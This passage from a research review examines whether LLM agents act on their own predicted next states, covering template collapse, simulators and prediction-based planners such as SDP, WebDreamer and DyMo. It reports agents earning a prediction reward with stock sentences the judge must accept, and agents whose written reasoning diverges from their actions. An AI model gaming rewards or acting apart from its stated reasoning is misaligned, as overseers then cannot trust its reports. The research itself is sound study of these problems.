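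But a prediction is weaker than a sentence like "Up is the correct move," which names the action. An agent that writes "the box will be in the corner" still has to work out that it should do something else. The prediction also comes late. In the grid experiment, the agent's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. Where Okcu and colleagues could identify the point at which the text settled on a move, the underlying preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. If agents using the structured format behave similarly, they have usually settled on an action before they start the prediction, and text added that late has the least influence.

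Driving models show the same dependence on text that states a decision. Lin and colleagues trained a model to write its reasoning about camera images from underground car parks and then choose a direction. Its F1 score, which penalizes both wrong and missed decisions, was 72.14%. The score fell to 11.84% when they replaced the reasoning with a fixed text that did not fit the scene, and to 16.80% when they kept the model's own description but reversed its direction words.

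These collapses are less surprising given that the original reasoning ends by stating the decision, for example to turn right. A model that has learned to copy this line will turn left when the line is changed to say left. In a second task, the model had to give a series of points for the car to drive through, which the reasoning does not contain, and the false text increased the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 meters. The model evidently followed its reasoning closely when it could copy the answer and relied on other information when it could not. A next-state prediction falls between these two cases, because it may or may not reveal which action produces the state it describes.

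### Filler text and explanations after the action

Lin and colleagues also ran a filler control. They replaced the reasoning with padding of equal length and measured the change in the probability of the correct decision:

$$c_r = \log p(d \mid v, q, r) - \log p(d \mid v, q, \tilde{r})$$

Here $d$ is the correct decision, $v$ the image, $q$ the instruction, $r$ the reasoning and $\tilde{r}$ the padding. In the car-park task $c_r$ averaged 1.81, so the correct decision was typically about six times as likely with the real reasoning as with padding. In the path task $c_r$ averaged 0.09, so the correct decision was typically only about 9% more likely. Extra tokens alone clearly did not produce the effect in the car-park task, although the padding may also have confused a model that had never seen it in that position.

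The same work compares reasoning before the action with an explanation after it. The later explanation cannot influence the action already chosen, so any benefit from it must come through training. The image effect in the table is the equivalent measure for replacing the camera image with a black frame.

| Order in training | Order in the test | F1 (%) | Effect of the text, $c_r$ | Effect of the image |
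|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning first | Reasoning first | 72.14 | 1.81 | 0.25 |
| Both orders | Reasoning first | 71.71 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Both orders | Action first | 74.04 | Not possible | 1.85 |
| Action first | Action first | 74.50 | Not possible | 1.27 |

The model trained on both orders gives the fairest comparison, because its weights are the same in both tests. It did 2.3 points better when it acted first. A model trained without any reasoning scored 73.49%, slightly below the model that learned to explain its actions afterwards. In a robot-manipulation test, the success rate was 62.0% without reasoning, 67.1% with reasoning before the action, and 69.2% with reasoning after it. These results suggest that such text is most useful as training material, at least for short tasks in which the agent mainly interprets what it sees. However, the text explained the decision, and an agent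 that has to plan many moves ahead may need to write before it acts.

An agent's success rate is also a poor measure of whether it uses the text it writes. In the first two rows, training on both orders reduced the effect of the reasoning from 1.81 to 0.31 but left the score almost unchanged. Two agents could therefore follow the structured format equally well and succeed equally often, even if only one of them used what it wrote.

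The closest experiment to a filler control for text-based household agents is the placebo experiment described earlier, which replaced the thoughts in the worked examples with a generic line. Verma and colleagues also tried thoughts that commented on past errors without guiding the next action. Performance in ALFWorld mostly held steady or improved with these too. Both experiments are weaker evidence than an edit to the agent's own text because they changed the examples in the prompt. An agent can still write something useful after reading an uninformative example.

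### When the text stops depending on the situation

Even an agent that follows its text closely gains nothing from writing the same thing in every situation. Training can push agents toward such repetition. Wang and colleagues report that *VAGEN*'s agents began with varied, detailed answers and ended with short templates, whether or not they received an accuracy reward. Early in training, a navigation agent described a phone on a table beside a trash can. Late in training, it wrote that it would "move forward-left to reach the pot", and in other scenes it changed little more than the direction and the object.

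A template like this may still be informative, since "forward-left" gives the agent a direction and a practised agent may need nothing more. The FrozenLake agent is a clearer failure. It predicted "The player will be at the position of the gift" on a turn when the player reached the goal, and again on a turn when the goal was still above and to the right of the player.

The judge's instructions allow it to reward such sentences. In FrozenLake, the judge must mark any prediction correct if the player is at the goal. In Sokoban, it must do the same once the box is on the target. On a winning turn, the agent can therefore earn the prediction reward without predicting anything specific. Turn-level credit makes it easier for agents to learn which sentences earn reward, which helps explain the stock sentences described earlier.

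The successor to *RAGEN* offers a way to detect the problem. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call it template collapse: the agent's reasoning still varies from one attempt to the next, but it no longer depends on the task in front of it. They separate the two kinds of variation with a standard identity,

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

where $X$ is everything the agent has read and $Z$ is its reasoning. The total variety of the reasoning is $H(Z)$. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input, and $H(Z \mid X)$ measures how much it varies when the input stays the same. Researchers often monitor only the last term, which can remain high while the mutual information falls towards zero.

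To estimate the mutual information between prompts and reasoning, they take a batch of prompts with the reasoning written for each and compute how probable each piece of reasoning would be under every prompt. They then count how often the reasoning is most probable under the prompt it was written for. Reasoning that mentions a box two squares below the player should fit its own Sokoban board better than most others. With 64 prompts, completely generic reasoning would match its own prompt only by chance, 1.56% of the time.

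During training, mutual information fell well before the success rate did. Across runs with different settings, one version of the measure had a correlation of 0.39 with success, while measures of variety had weak negative correlations. Although the 0.39 correlation is only moderate, it makes mutual information a more useful warning sign than variety.

Wang and colleagues trace the collapse to tasks on which every attempt earns nearly the same reward. Rewards on these tasks provide little information about which reasoning works. The training objective also contains terms that keep the model close to its starting point or encourage variety, and these affect the reasoning in the same way on every task. When the rewards barely differ, these terms dominate the update. Wang and colleagues propose training only on the tasks whose rewards vary most between attempts.

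With this filter, the best score of an image-reading agent built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from the model family used in *VAGEN*, rose from 65.0% to 77.0% in Sokoban and from 19.5% to 79.0% in FrozenLake. In *VAGEN*'s FrozenLake comparison, the structured format scored 3 points higher than free reasoning. A comparison between formats could therefore depend heavily on which agents collapsed during training.

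These agents reasoned without a required format, so the experiments do not measure how often collapse occurs in the structured format. A format reward should do little to prevent collapse, because a fixed template receives the full reward. A strict accuracy reward should help, because a generic state description will be false on most boards. Neither mutual information nor accuracy measures whether the agent acts on what it writes.

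### Correct reasoning followed by a different action

An agent can also write specific, correct reasoning and then act against it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) measured this in a choice between several options with unknown payoffs. A good strategy sometimes picks a little-known option, and UCB, a standard algorithm, does this by adding a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried options. Gemma2 27B worked through the algorithm correctly in 87% of its written rationales. In those cases, it took the best action only 21% of the time and the greedy action, the option that looked best among those it had already tried, 58% of the time.

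The calculation in these rationales bears directly on which option to choose, so misapplying it is more striking than failing to draw the right lesson from a prediction. Reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning reduced the problem in smaller Gemma2 models but did not eliminate it, raising the share of options they tried by 12%. Training may therefore be able to teach an agent to use its predictions, but a prompt that only asks for predictions does not ensure that the agent will use them.

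The grid-world agent showed a similar gap. In three cases, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked a move when Okcu and colleagues asked about it separately, yet it chose that move when acting as the agent. Three examples cannot show how common this is, and the agent had not written the answer down before acting. A larger count points in the same direction. The agent's preferred move changed 682 times during its reasoning, but only 14 of those changes came with a change in whether any of its six answers about the current state was correct. Most of the changes therefore had a cause other than a corrected view of the board.

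The audit by Che and colleagues found that models with very different expectations about the next observation still tended to choose similar actions. Given all this evidence, it is unsafe to assume that a correct prediction guides the action. But the evidence concerns only free reasoning or knowledge elicited separately, so it does not show that agents trained in the structured format ignore their predictions.

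### Making the agent act on its prediction

Developers can avoid relying on the agent's goodwill by building the prediction into the program that runs it. Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026), in *State-Centric Decision Process* (SDP), divide the work as follows:

1. The agent writes a series of conditions leading from the present situation to the goal, such as "the athlete's average pace is computed".
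2. It chooses an action intended to make the next condition true.
3. After the action, a language model checks the new observation against that condition.
4. If the condition holds, the agent moves on to the next one. Otherwise it tries another action, and after a set number of failures it writes a new plan.

Each condition comes before the agent names an action, so it works as a goal. The step that chooses the action receives only the current condition and the next one, so the action has to depend on the prediction. If one action satisfies several conditions, the agent skips ahead.

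Jeong and colleagues compared SDP with other methods that need no training. The scores are percentages, except in ScienceWorld, where they are average points out of 100.

| Benchmark | Task | Best other method | SDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | Planning trips within a budget and other limits | 44.4 | 65.6 |
| AssistantBench | Answering questions from the web | 28.3 | 31.8 |
| ScienceWorld | Science experiments in text | 47.9 | 59.2 |
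| HotpotQA (F1) | Questions needing two facts | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| MuSiQue (F1) | Questions needing up to four facts | 43.8 | 51.9 |

SDP's lead in ScienceWorld was largest on long tasks, where it scored 50.4 and the next best method scored 34.8. In AssistantBench, the check rejected at least one attempt on about 40% of the steps it eventually approved. The conditions therefore often changed what the agent did next, and no one has shown this for the prediction in the structured format.

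The largest gain, on TravelPlanner, is the hardest to attribute to prediction. SDP offers the agent only options that already satisfy the budget and other constraints, so part of the improvement comes from that filter. Several of the other methods also used different language models, and SDP makes more model calls per step than a ReAct agent.

Jeong and colleagues estimated how SDP would score if every condition passed automatically, by rescaling scores with factors computed from the recorded attempts. The estimated score fell from 59.2 to 15.7 in ScienceWorld and from 51.9 to 10.1 on MuSiQue. The weakened agent also did worse than ReAct, which uses no conditions and scored 36.4 in ScienceWorld. An agent that treats every prediction as fulfilled goes on to plan from situations that do not exist. SDP therefore depends on its check, but a fair test of the conditions themselves would compare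 SDP with a free-reasoning agent that has the same number of model calls and its own check on progress.

The check is a language model and makes mistakes. When it approved the final goal, the answer was correct 79% of the time in HotpotQA and 60% in MuSiQue. In ScienceWorld, wrong verdicts were the main cause of failure. The check also runs only after the environment has carried out the action. That is soon enough for a web search, which the agent can repeat with different words. In Sokoban, the agent would push the box into the corner before discovering that it was stuck, and no later action could free it.

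## Whether agents can use a correct prediction

An agent may plan badly because its predictions are wrong or because it cannot use them well. Researchers can separate the two causes by giving the agent predictions that are always correct. If wrong predictions are the only problem, the agent should then plan much better.

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026), Cheng Qian and colleagues let nine models try out actions in an exact copy of the environment before acting. Most did slightly worse than they did without it. Results have been better with methods in which a program simulates several actions and picks the most promising one, but these methods also use many more model calls.

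### An exact copy of the environment

All nine models read images as well as text. They attempted four of the tasks used in *VAGEN*: FrozenLake, Sokoban, navigation and robot manipulation. When an agent can use the simulator, a turn goes like this:

1. The agent looks at a picture of the current state, describes it and reasons.
2. It gives up to three actions and chooses whether to carry them out for real or only simulate them.
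3. If it simulates, the program copies the environment, plays the actions in the copy and returns up to three pictures of the result. The real environment does not change.
4. The pictures join the agent's history, and the next turn begins.

There were three conditions. With the simulator hidden, the agent was not told about it, and every action it took was real. With optional access, the agent could decide when to simulate. In the compulsory condition, the prompt instructed the agent to simulate actions before carrying them out. The table gives average success rates, and the last column shows the share of attempts in which each model used the simulator at least once when it had the choice.

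| Model | Hidden | Optional | Compulsory | Attempts with optional use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 18.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 20.8 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 99.6 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 6.6 |
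| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 22.1 |

When models could choose whether to use the simulator, six got worse, one stayed level and two improved slightly. The usage rates are consistent with 684 attempts per model. If that is correct, GPT-5 succeeded in 64 attempts that it had failed without the simulator and failed in 58 that it had solved, so its gain could easily be chance. Llama-4-Maverick, which used the simulator most, had 79 new successes and 134 new failures, so its decline is harder to attribute to chance.

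No model solved more than 14% of the Sokoban puzzles in any condition, even though a simulator should help in Sokoban by letting the agent check whether a push will trap the box.

### What the declines measure

Some of the changes under optional access were not caused by using the simulator. In navigation, Qwen2.5-VL-72B used the simulator in only one of 300 attempts, but the result changed in 31% of the 300, with nearly equal numbers of gains and losses. These changes must come from variation between runs or from the longer prompt that explains the simulator. Qian and colleagues count such cases as ones where the simulator "helps" or "hurts", so their counts overstate how often it did either.

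The larger decline under compulsory use has a more mundane explanation, which is that simulation left the agents few turns to act. Each attempt was limited to 15 turns, and in the published algorithm each simulation counts as one. GPT-4o-mini averaged 12.3 simulations in attempts that lasted 14.4 turns, leaving about two turns for real actions. Without the simulator, it had used 9.3 turns. An agent with so few turns to act would probably fail even if it understood every simulation perfectly. Qian and colleagues report no meaningful difference in the length of attempts between conditions, but in their own figures GPT-5's average rose from 7.7 turns to 11.3.

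The limit matters less in FrozenLake, where a few moves are enough. GPT-5's success rate there rose from 0.77 with the simulator hidden to 0.89 with optional access and 0.91 with compulsory use. This is the study's best evidence that a capable model can benefit from correct predictions. But GPT-5 used the optional simulator in only a fifth of its FrozenLake attempts, and its share of valid actions rose from 35% to 52%, so something else in the prompt may have contributed to the improvement.

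### How agents misused correct results

Qian and colleagues read 60 cases to find out why simulation failed to help, and listed the causes. GPT-4o then compared each agent's attempts with and without the simulator and chose the main cause. Its choices matched the human judgments in 82% of the 60 cases.

In many of the failures on the four agent tasks, the agent kept repeating actions or revised its plan after each simulation without making progress. Some agents misread the pictures or lost track of the task. Attempts with more simulations also succeeded less often, but this does not prove that extra simulations cause failure, since an agent that is already stuck has more reason to simulate.

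Qian and colleagues also noticed that agents tended to use the simulator to confirm a single guess, which cannot show that another move would have been better. They suggest that agents simulate several options and compare the results.

The set-up may have encouraged some of the misuse. The prompt describes the simulator's output as "predictive, not authoritative", although it was exact for these tasks, so an agent that discounted a correct result was following reasonable advice. Simulated and real pictures also went into the same history, so an agent could confuse what it had only simulated with what had happened.

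None of the nine models, all now old, had practised with the simulator, and an agent trained with such a tool might learn to use it well. Unlike writing a prediction, calling the simulator also takes a turn and returns pictures that the agent has to interpret. The experiment therefore shows that supplying accurate predictions is not enough to make an untrained agent plan better, but not that agents ignore their own predictions.

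### A world model that learns while the agent works

A second way to test the value of accuracy is to improve a language model's predictions while leaving the agent unchanged. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called WorldEvolver. "Self-evolving" means the predictions improve during use, although the model's weights stay fixed.

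WorldEvolver keeps two kinds of memory. One stores every action the agent has taken, with the observations before and after it. The other stores rules that a language model writes whenever a prediction is wrong. When the agent drafts an action, WorldEvolver retrieves the five past actions with the most similar wording and uses them, along with the rules, to predict what the new action will do. The agent may see this prediction and revise its draft.

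The memories made the predictions far more accurate. With Gemma-4-26B, the share of predictions that exactly matched the real observation rose from 3.6% to 52.9% in ALFWorld and from 0.4% to 51.6% in ScienceWorld. The effect on planning was much smaller. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved at least once in five attempts, using the ReAct and ReflAct prompts described earlier.

| Agent | ALFWorld, no predictions | ALFWorld, WorldEvolver | ScienceWorld, no predictions | ScienceWorld, WorldEvolver |
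|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B, ReAct | 23.9 | 26.1 | 44.4 | 52.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B, ReflAct | 26.1 | 27.6 | 42.2 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct | 49.3 | 50.8 | 65.6 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ReflAct | 50.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 | 63.3 |

Gemma improved in all four cases, by at most three of 134 tasks in ALFWorld and by seven of 90 in ScienceWorld. GPT-5.4-mini improved in two cases and got worse in two. The confidence intervals overlap in every comparison. Zhang and colleagues think the stronger model can already predict most consequences without help.

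One reason for the small effect is that Gemma seldom changed its draft after seeing a prediction, revising it on between 5.3% and 16.7% of steps. Clearing the memories before each task lowered success in ScienceWorld by only 1.1 points, although in the separate prediction test, clearing them before each sequence of actions cut exact matches from 51.6% to 20.7%. The two tests are not quite equivalent, because in the planning test the agent kept its memories across the five attempts at each task.

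Zhang and colleagues also ran a preliminary test in which a ReAct agent chose the same action as a teacher more often when it saw perfect predictions and less often when it saw noisy ones. This conflicts with the simulator results, but the test may have been too easy. If the perfect prediction was the recorded result of the teacher's own action, it could have helped the agent guess that action.

### Letting a program make the choice

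In both of these experiments, the agent decides what to do with a prediction. In other methods, the language model proposes several actions and predicts the result of each, and a program makes the decision by comparing the predicted results using a fixed rule.

An early example is RAP, which Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*. They tested it on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. One language model plays two roles. With one prompt it rates possible moves, and with another it predicts how the blocks will stand after a move. The program builds a tree of predicted states and searches it with a standard algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search. At each state $s$ already in the tree, it follows the move

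$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \left[ Q(s,a) + w \sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}} \right]$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated future reward for move $a$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried that move. The second term is a bonus for seldom-tried moves, like the one in the UCB algorithm mentioned earlier, and the weight $w$ sets its size.

RAP, using a model with 33 billion parameters, solved an average of 64% of problems that need two, four or six moves, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning solved almost none. Much of this gain may come from the surrounding program, which offered only legal moves and based part of each reward on how many goal conditions the predicted state would satisfy. An agent on an ordinary website has no such list of legal moves or exact measure of progress.

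*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to websites with a system called WebDreamer. The model suggests several actions, such as clicking "Electronics" or typing "Disk" into a search box, and discards irrelevant ones. It then briefly describes how each remaining action would change the page. GPT-4o rates each predicted result several times as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the program carries out the action with the highest average rating.

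The table shows success rates in percent for different predictors within the same procedure. Dreamer-7B is a version of Qwen2-VL-7B that Gu and colleagues trained on 3.1 million web interactions.

| Method | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without simulation | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o predicts | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer, Qwen2-VL-7B predicts | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
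| WebDreamer, Dreamer-7B predicts | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |
| Search by trying actions for real | 26.2 | Not tested | Not tested |

The success rate rose on all three benchmarks when GPT-4o made the predictions, but on only one when the untrained 7-billion-parameter model made them, so the quality of the predictions mattered as well as the procedure. Searching by actually trying actions did best in VisualWebArena, but it requires resetting the website after each wrong attempt, which is impossible once an agent has placed a real order.

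Gu and colleagues also tested ranking without predictions by removing the simulation step and having the model score the candidate actions directly. On the shopping tasks, this helped only a little and fell well short of the full method. The predictions therefore seem useful, though the full method also gave the model more text and more calls.

### One choice among tool calls, step by step

When an agent calls a software tool, exact inputs matter more than word choice, and one wrong value can make the call fail. In *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, Guo, Domingues and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write such calls and to predict what the tool would return, using a method they call DyMo. Each predicted result begins with a marker for success or failure.

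Their training data include a request for the humidity in Miami over the next seven days. One recorded call sets the number of days to 7 and returns a forecast. Another sets it to −7 and returns an error saying that the tool expected a positive number. Here is how the trained model would choose between the two, with invented probabilities:

1. The model reads the request and the description of the tool, and writes two calls, one with 7 days and one with −7.
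2. It reads the request with the first call and predicts the result. It gives the success marker a probability of 0.97.
3. It does the same for the second call and gives the success marker a probability of 0.04.
4. The program compares the two probabilities and sends only the first call to the real tool.

In general, the model writes $k$ calls $y_1, \dots, y_k$ for a request $x$, and the program picks

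$$j^* = \arg\max_{j}\; \pi(z_{\text{pass}} \mid x, y_j)$$

where $z_{\text{pass}}$ is the success marker. The model never has to decide what the prediction implies, which is the step where many of the simulator-using agents went wrong. The real tool also runs only once. That is important for payments and bookings, which an agent cannot safely repeat until one works.

On a standard set of 683 tool-use requests, the success rate rose from 84.3% with one candidate to 86.7% with two and 88.4% with 64, so most of the gain came from the second candidate. The model also scored 86.7% when it just wrote its most probable call, which takes less compute than generating 64 candidates. Using 64 candidates solved only about 12 more requests than that method.

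The method works because the model is better at predicting whether a call will succeed than at writing one that does. Before reinforcement learning, its pass-or-fail predictions were right 93.6% of the time, while 72.8% of its own calls succeeded. The model can also make no call if no candidate meets a set threshold. With a strict threshold and 64 candidates, it made no call for 13.3% of requests, and roughly 94.5% of the calls it did make were correct.

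However, the choice depends only on the success marker, so the model doesn't need to predict the forecast for Miami. This is closer to checking an answer than to predicting the next state. Each test was also a single request, so the results provide little evidence about planning over many steps.

### Why comparison still depends on accuracy

A program that always picks the best-looking result has a weakness of its own. Some actions look good only because the model has predicted their results too favorably, and the program is especially likely to pick those. Suppose the predicted value of action $i$ is its true value plus an error:

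$$\hat{V}_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i$$

If all the actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the agent will overestimate the best-looking of two actions by $0.56\sigma$ on average, and the best-looking of ten by $1.54\sigma$. In this case, considering more actions makes the agent more optimistic without improving its choice.

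*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and carry them out at the same time. The paper's agent played against six copies of an existing program. At each movement phase, the agent sampled up to ten sets of orders, a language model predicted the board after each set, and the agent chose the set with the best predicted result.

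When the language model was given the other players' orders, the agent gained more territory as it considered more options. With ten options, it did nearly as well as an agent that used the game's exact rules to compute each result. When the language model was given only the agent's own orders, considering more options kept raising the predicted benefit of the chosen orders but brought almost no actual gain.

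Agents had access to correct results in both the experiment with exact rules and the one with nine vision-language models, but they gained consistently only in the first, where a fixed rule made the comparison. The tasks and agents were very different, so this contrast is suggestive at best. The Diplomacy agent also had information that no real player has, since opponents keep their orders secret until everyone has written them.

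Other recent methods try to make the compared predictions more reliable by drawing on experience. *WebATLAS* (2025) looks up the result of each candidate action in a map of the website instead of having a language model predict it. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2025), the agent extracts short facts from earlier attempts, such as the position of a hole in FrozenLake. The model then uses these facts to predict the result of each action, and a search compares the possible paths. This method earned higher total rewards than ReAct and Reflexion. It also earned more than search without the facts, which suggests that looking at more alternatives is not enough if the predictions are poor.

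### Comparing alternatives at equal cost

The evidence favors comparing several actions over predicting the result of one. Agents that saw predictions for a single draft action gained little or nothing overall, while WebDreamer, DyMo and the Diplomacy agent improved when they could choose among alternatives. But no experiment here compares the two approaches in the same agent, and the methods that compare actions generally used more computation.

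| Method | Main comparison | Equal number of model calls? |
|---|---|---|
| RAP | Step-by-step reasoning | No, because the search adds calls to predict and score moves |
| WebDreamer | Acting without simulation | No, and each task took two to three times as long |
| DyMo | One candidate call | No, because every extra candidate needs its own prediction |
| Diplomacy agent | One set of orders | No, because every extra set needs its own prediction |

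Guo and colleagues include one comparison with equal numbers of candidates, but the other method tries every candidate in the real environment and counts a success if any of them works. They treat this as an upper bound. The comparison cannot show whether predictions are a good use of extra calls, because the other method sees the true results without having to predict them.

A simpler alternative is majority voting, in which the model writes several actions without predictions and the program takes the most common one. RAP outperformed step-by-step reasoning with majority voting on mathematics and logic problems, but Guo and colleagues report no such comparison for tool calls. If writing a call takes as much compute as predicting its result, choosing among 32 calls by their predicted results takes as much compute as voting among 64 calls, and the vote might do just as well.

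A fair test would give three versions of one agent the same number of calls per turn. The first, the only one that resembles the structured format, would draft an action, predict its result and revise the draft until it ran out of calls. The second would predict the results of several different actions and choose the best. The third would use all its calls to vote on an action.

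## When a prediction is worth making

The third question dividing the four views is whether an agent should predict before every action or only before some. The structured format requires a prediction on every turn, even when the right action is obvious. A prediction is worth making when it improves the choice of action enough to justify the extra computation. Whether it improves the choice depends on how reliable the prediction is compared with the agent's first choice.

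### The break-even accuracy

Suppose an agent's first choice of action is right 70% of the time. Before acting, the agent predicts the result and uses the prediction to judge whether the choice is right. This judgement is correct at rate $a$. If the agent judges the choice wrong, it picks another action, which is right half the time. The table shows the outcomes for 100 choices.

| | $a = 0.6$ | $a = 0.7$ | $a = 0.8$ |
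|---|---|---|---|
| Right first choices the agent keeps | 42 | 49 | 56 |
| Right first choices it swaps for another right action | 14 | 10.5 | 7 |
| Wrong first choices it swaps for a right action | 9 | 10.5 | 12 |
| Right actions in total | 65 | 70 | 75 |
| Change from acting at once | −5 | 0 | +5 |

If $p$ is the share of first choices that are right and $a$ is the share of predictions that are right, the average gain per choice is $(a-p)/2$. The gain is zero at $a = p$, so an agent that chooses better needs more accurate predictions to benefit from them. An agent whose first choice is right 90% of the time does worse if it checks that choice with predictions that are right 80% of the time. A judge that approved every action would be right as often as the agent's first choices, so predictions are useful only if they are right more often than that.

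The break-even point also depends on how good the replacement is. If the replacement is right at rate $r$, and the judgement is equally accurate for right and wrong choices, the agent breaks even at

$$a^* = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + r(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.7$, an agent whose second ideas are right 30% of the time needs its predictions to be about 84% accurate. If its second ideas are as good as its first, any accuracy above 50% is enough.

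The forecasts from Guo and colleagues' tool-calling model were far more reliable than its calls, which put it well above the threshold. The rule also fits the WorldEvolver results, where predictions helped Gemma more consistently than the stronger GPT-5.4-mini.

Predictions also use resources. If a right action is worth $V$ more than a wrong one, and the resources for a prediction are worth $c$ in the same units, the agent in the table should predict only when $V(a-p)/2 > c$. Higher stakes can justify using more resources on a prediction, but only if the prediction is more reliable than the agent.

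### How errors compound

An agent that looks several steps ahead has to predict each state from the one it has just predicted, so early errors carry forward. If each step is right with probability $q$ and errors are independent, all $t$ steps in a chain are right with probability $q^t$. At 90% accuracy per step, a five-step chain is entirely right about 59% of the time and a ten-step chain about 35%. For the agent in the example, a three-step chain is right 73% of the time and could still help. A four-step chain is right 66% of the time, which is below break-even if the agent's judgement is right only when every step is right.

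Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to give the length at which the chance of an error-free run falls to $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln q}$$

If each one-step prediction is 90% accurate and errors are independent, the chance that every prediction so far is correct falls below one half at step 7. At 99% accuracy, it does so at step 69. Small improvements in one-step accuracy can therefore let an agent usefully predict many more steps ahead.

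But errors are unlikely to be independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of numbers and had them keep a running total, a task that needs no planning. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still error-free. When the researchers inserted mistakes into the history, models made more mistakes on later turns, except for those that reasoned at length before answering. The experiment tested how well models carry out a plan, but a chain of predictions has the same structure because each prediction builds on the last.

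Prediction errors can compound when an agent predicts several steps ahead. The structured format largely avoids this because the agent usually predicts only the result of its next action and then receives a real observation.

### An agent that chooses how far to look ahead

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine-then-Plan*, let the agent decide on each turn how many steps to imagine, including none. A second language model, which they fine-tuned on records of the environment, predicts the states. A turn of their method, ITP, goes like this:

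1. The agent reads the task and the current state and chooses a number of steps $K$, up to 5 in ALFWorld and 8 in ScienceWorld.
2. The agent proposes an action and the second model predicts the next state. They alternate until they have imagined $K$ steps.
3. The agent reads the imagined steps, looks for progress and problems, and chooses its real action.

One version of ITP relies on prompting alone. In the other, a small added layer learns to choose $K$. Expert demonstrations do not say how far the expert looked ahead, so Liu and colleagues created labels by finding the number of imagined steps that made the expert's action $a_t^*$ most probable, less a penalty for each step:

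$$\tilde{K}_t = \arg\max_{k} \left[\log p(a_t^* \mid s_t, \hat{\tau}_t^{(k)}) - \lambda k\right]$$

Here $\hat{\tau}_t^{(k)}$ is the imagined sequence of $k$ steps and $\lambda$ is the penalty. After fine-tuning on these labels, the agent trains by reinforcement learning, with a similar deduction from its reward for every step it imagines.

The table gives success rates in percent for agents built on Qwen3-8B. IWM, from *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, uses prediction only during training.

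| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 19.3 | 9.8 | 8.6 |
| RAP (tree search) | 28.6 | 15.5 | 27.1 |
| ITP, prompting only | 41.4 | 20.6 | 19.9 |
| Imitation of experts | 70.7 | 56.7 | 49.7 |
| IWM | 82.1 | 59.3 | 54.3 |
| ITP, trained | 88.6 | 61.9 | 57.0 |

The prompted agent more than doubled ReAct's score in all three columns. Some of the gain comes from a second model, trained on the environment, that the ReAct agent did not have. When Liu and colleagues replaced this model with DeepSeek-V3.2, which is far larger but was not trained on the environment, the prompted agent did noticeably worse.

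They also tested whether extra computation could explain the gain. An agent that used a similar amount of computation to choose among several candidate actions, without making predictions, solved 36.4% of ALFWorld tasks, five percentage points fewer than prompted ITP. The experiments in the previous section lacked a comparison at equal computation. This one comes close and favors prediction, although the difference is only seven of 140 tasks.

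The trained agent's lead is harder to attribute to look-ahead. Without the reinforcement learning stage, the agent scored 71.4% in ALFWorld, barely above plain imitation, and averaged 46.0% in ScienceWorld, against about 54% for imitation. Liu and colleagues conclude that this stage teaches the agent when to imagine. But the stage also rewards the agent for completing tasks, and neither IWM nor the imitation agent had that practice. Giving an agent the same reinforcement learning with $K$ fixed at zero would separate the effect of learning when to imagine from the effect of practising the tasks.

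When the agent always imagined the same number of steps ahead, its success rate in ALFWorld was highest at three steps and fell beyond that. The predicted facts also became less accurate further ahead, which is consistent with compounding errors. Choosing the number of steps, $K$, on each turn gave a higher success rate than any fixed number and used far fewer tokens. It also did better than choosing $K$ at random, so the benefit did not come just from varying the number of steps.

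### What predictions cost in tokens and time

Look-ahead makes ITP slow. The trained agent took a median of 14.2 seconds per decision, and the imagining alone took a median of 7.8 seconds. One decision in twenty took more than 31.8 seconds. The agent finished about 12 tasks an hour on two A100 processors. Look-ahead added roughly a fifth as many tokens as it would have if the agent had imagined the maximum number of steps on every turn.

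Two other experiments measured how compute use and success change with how often an agent plans. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) used Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and scored agents by the share of the maximum reward they earned. The agents could write plans in any form and did not have to include predictions. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to write plans that list actions and the states they should produce, and tested it on mathematics, science, data analysis and web research.

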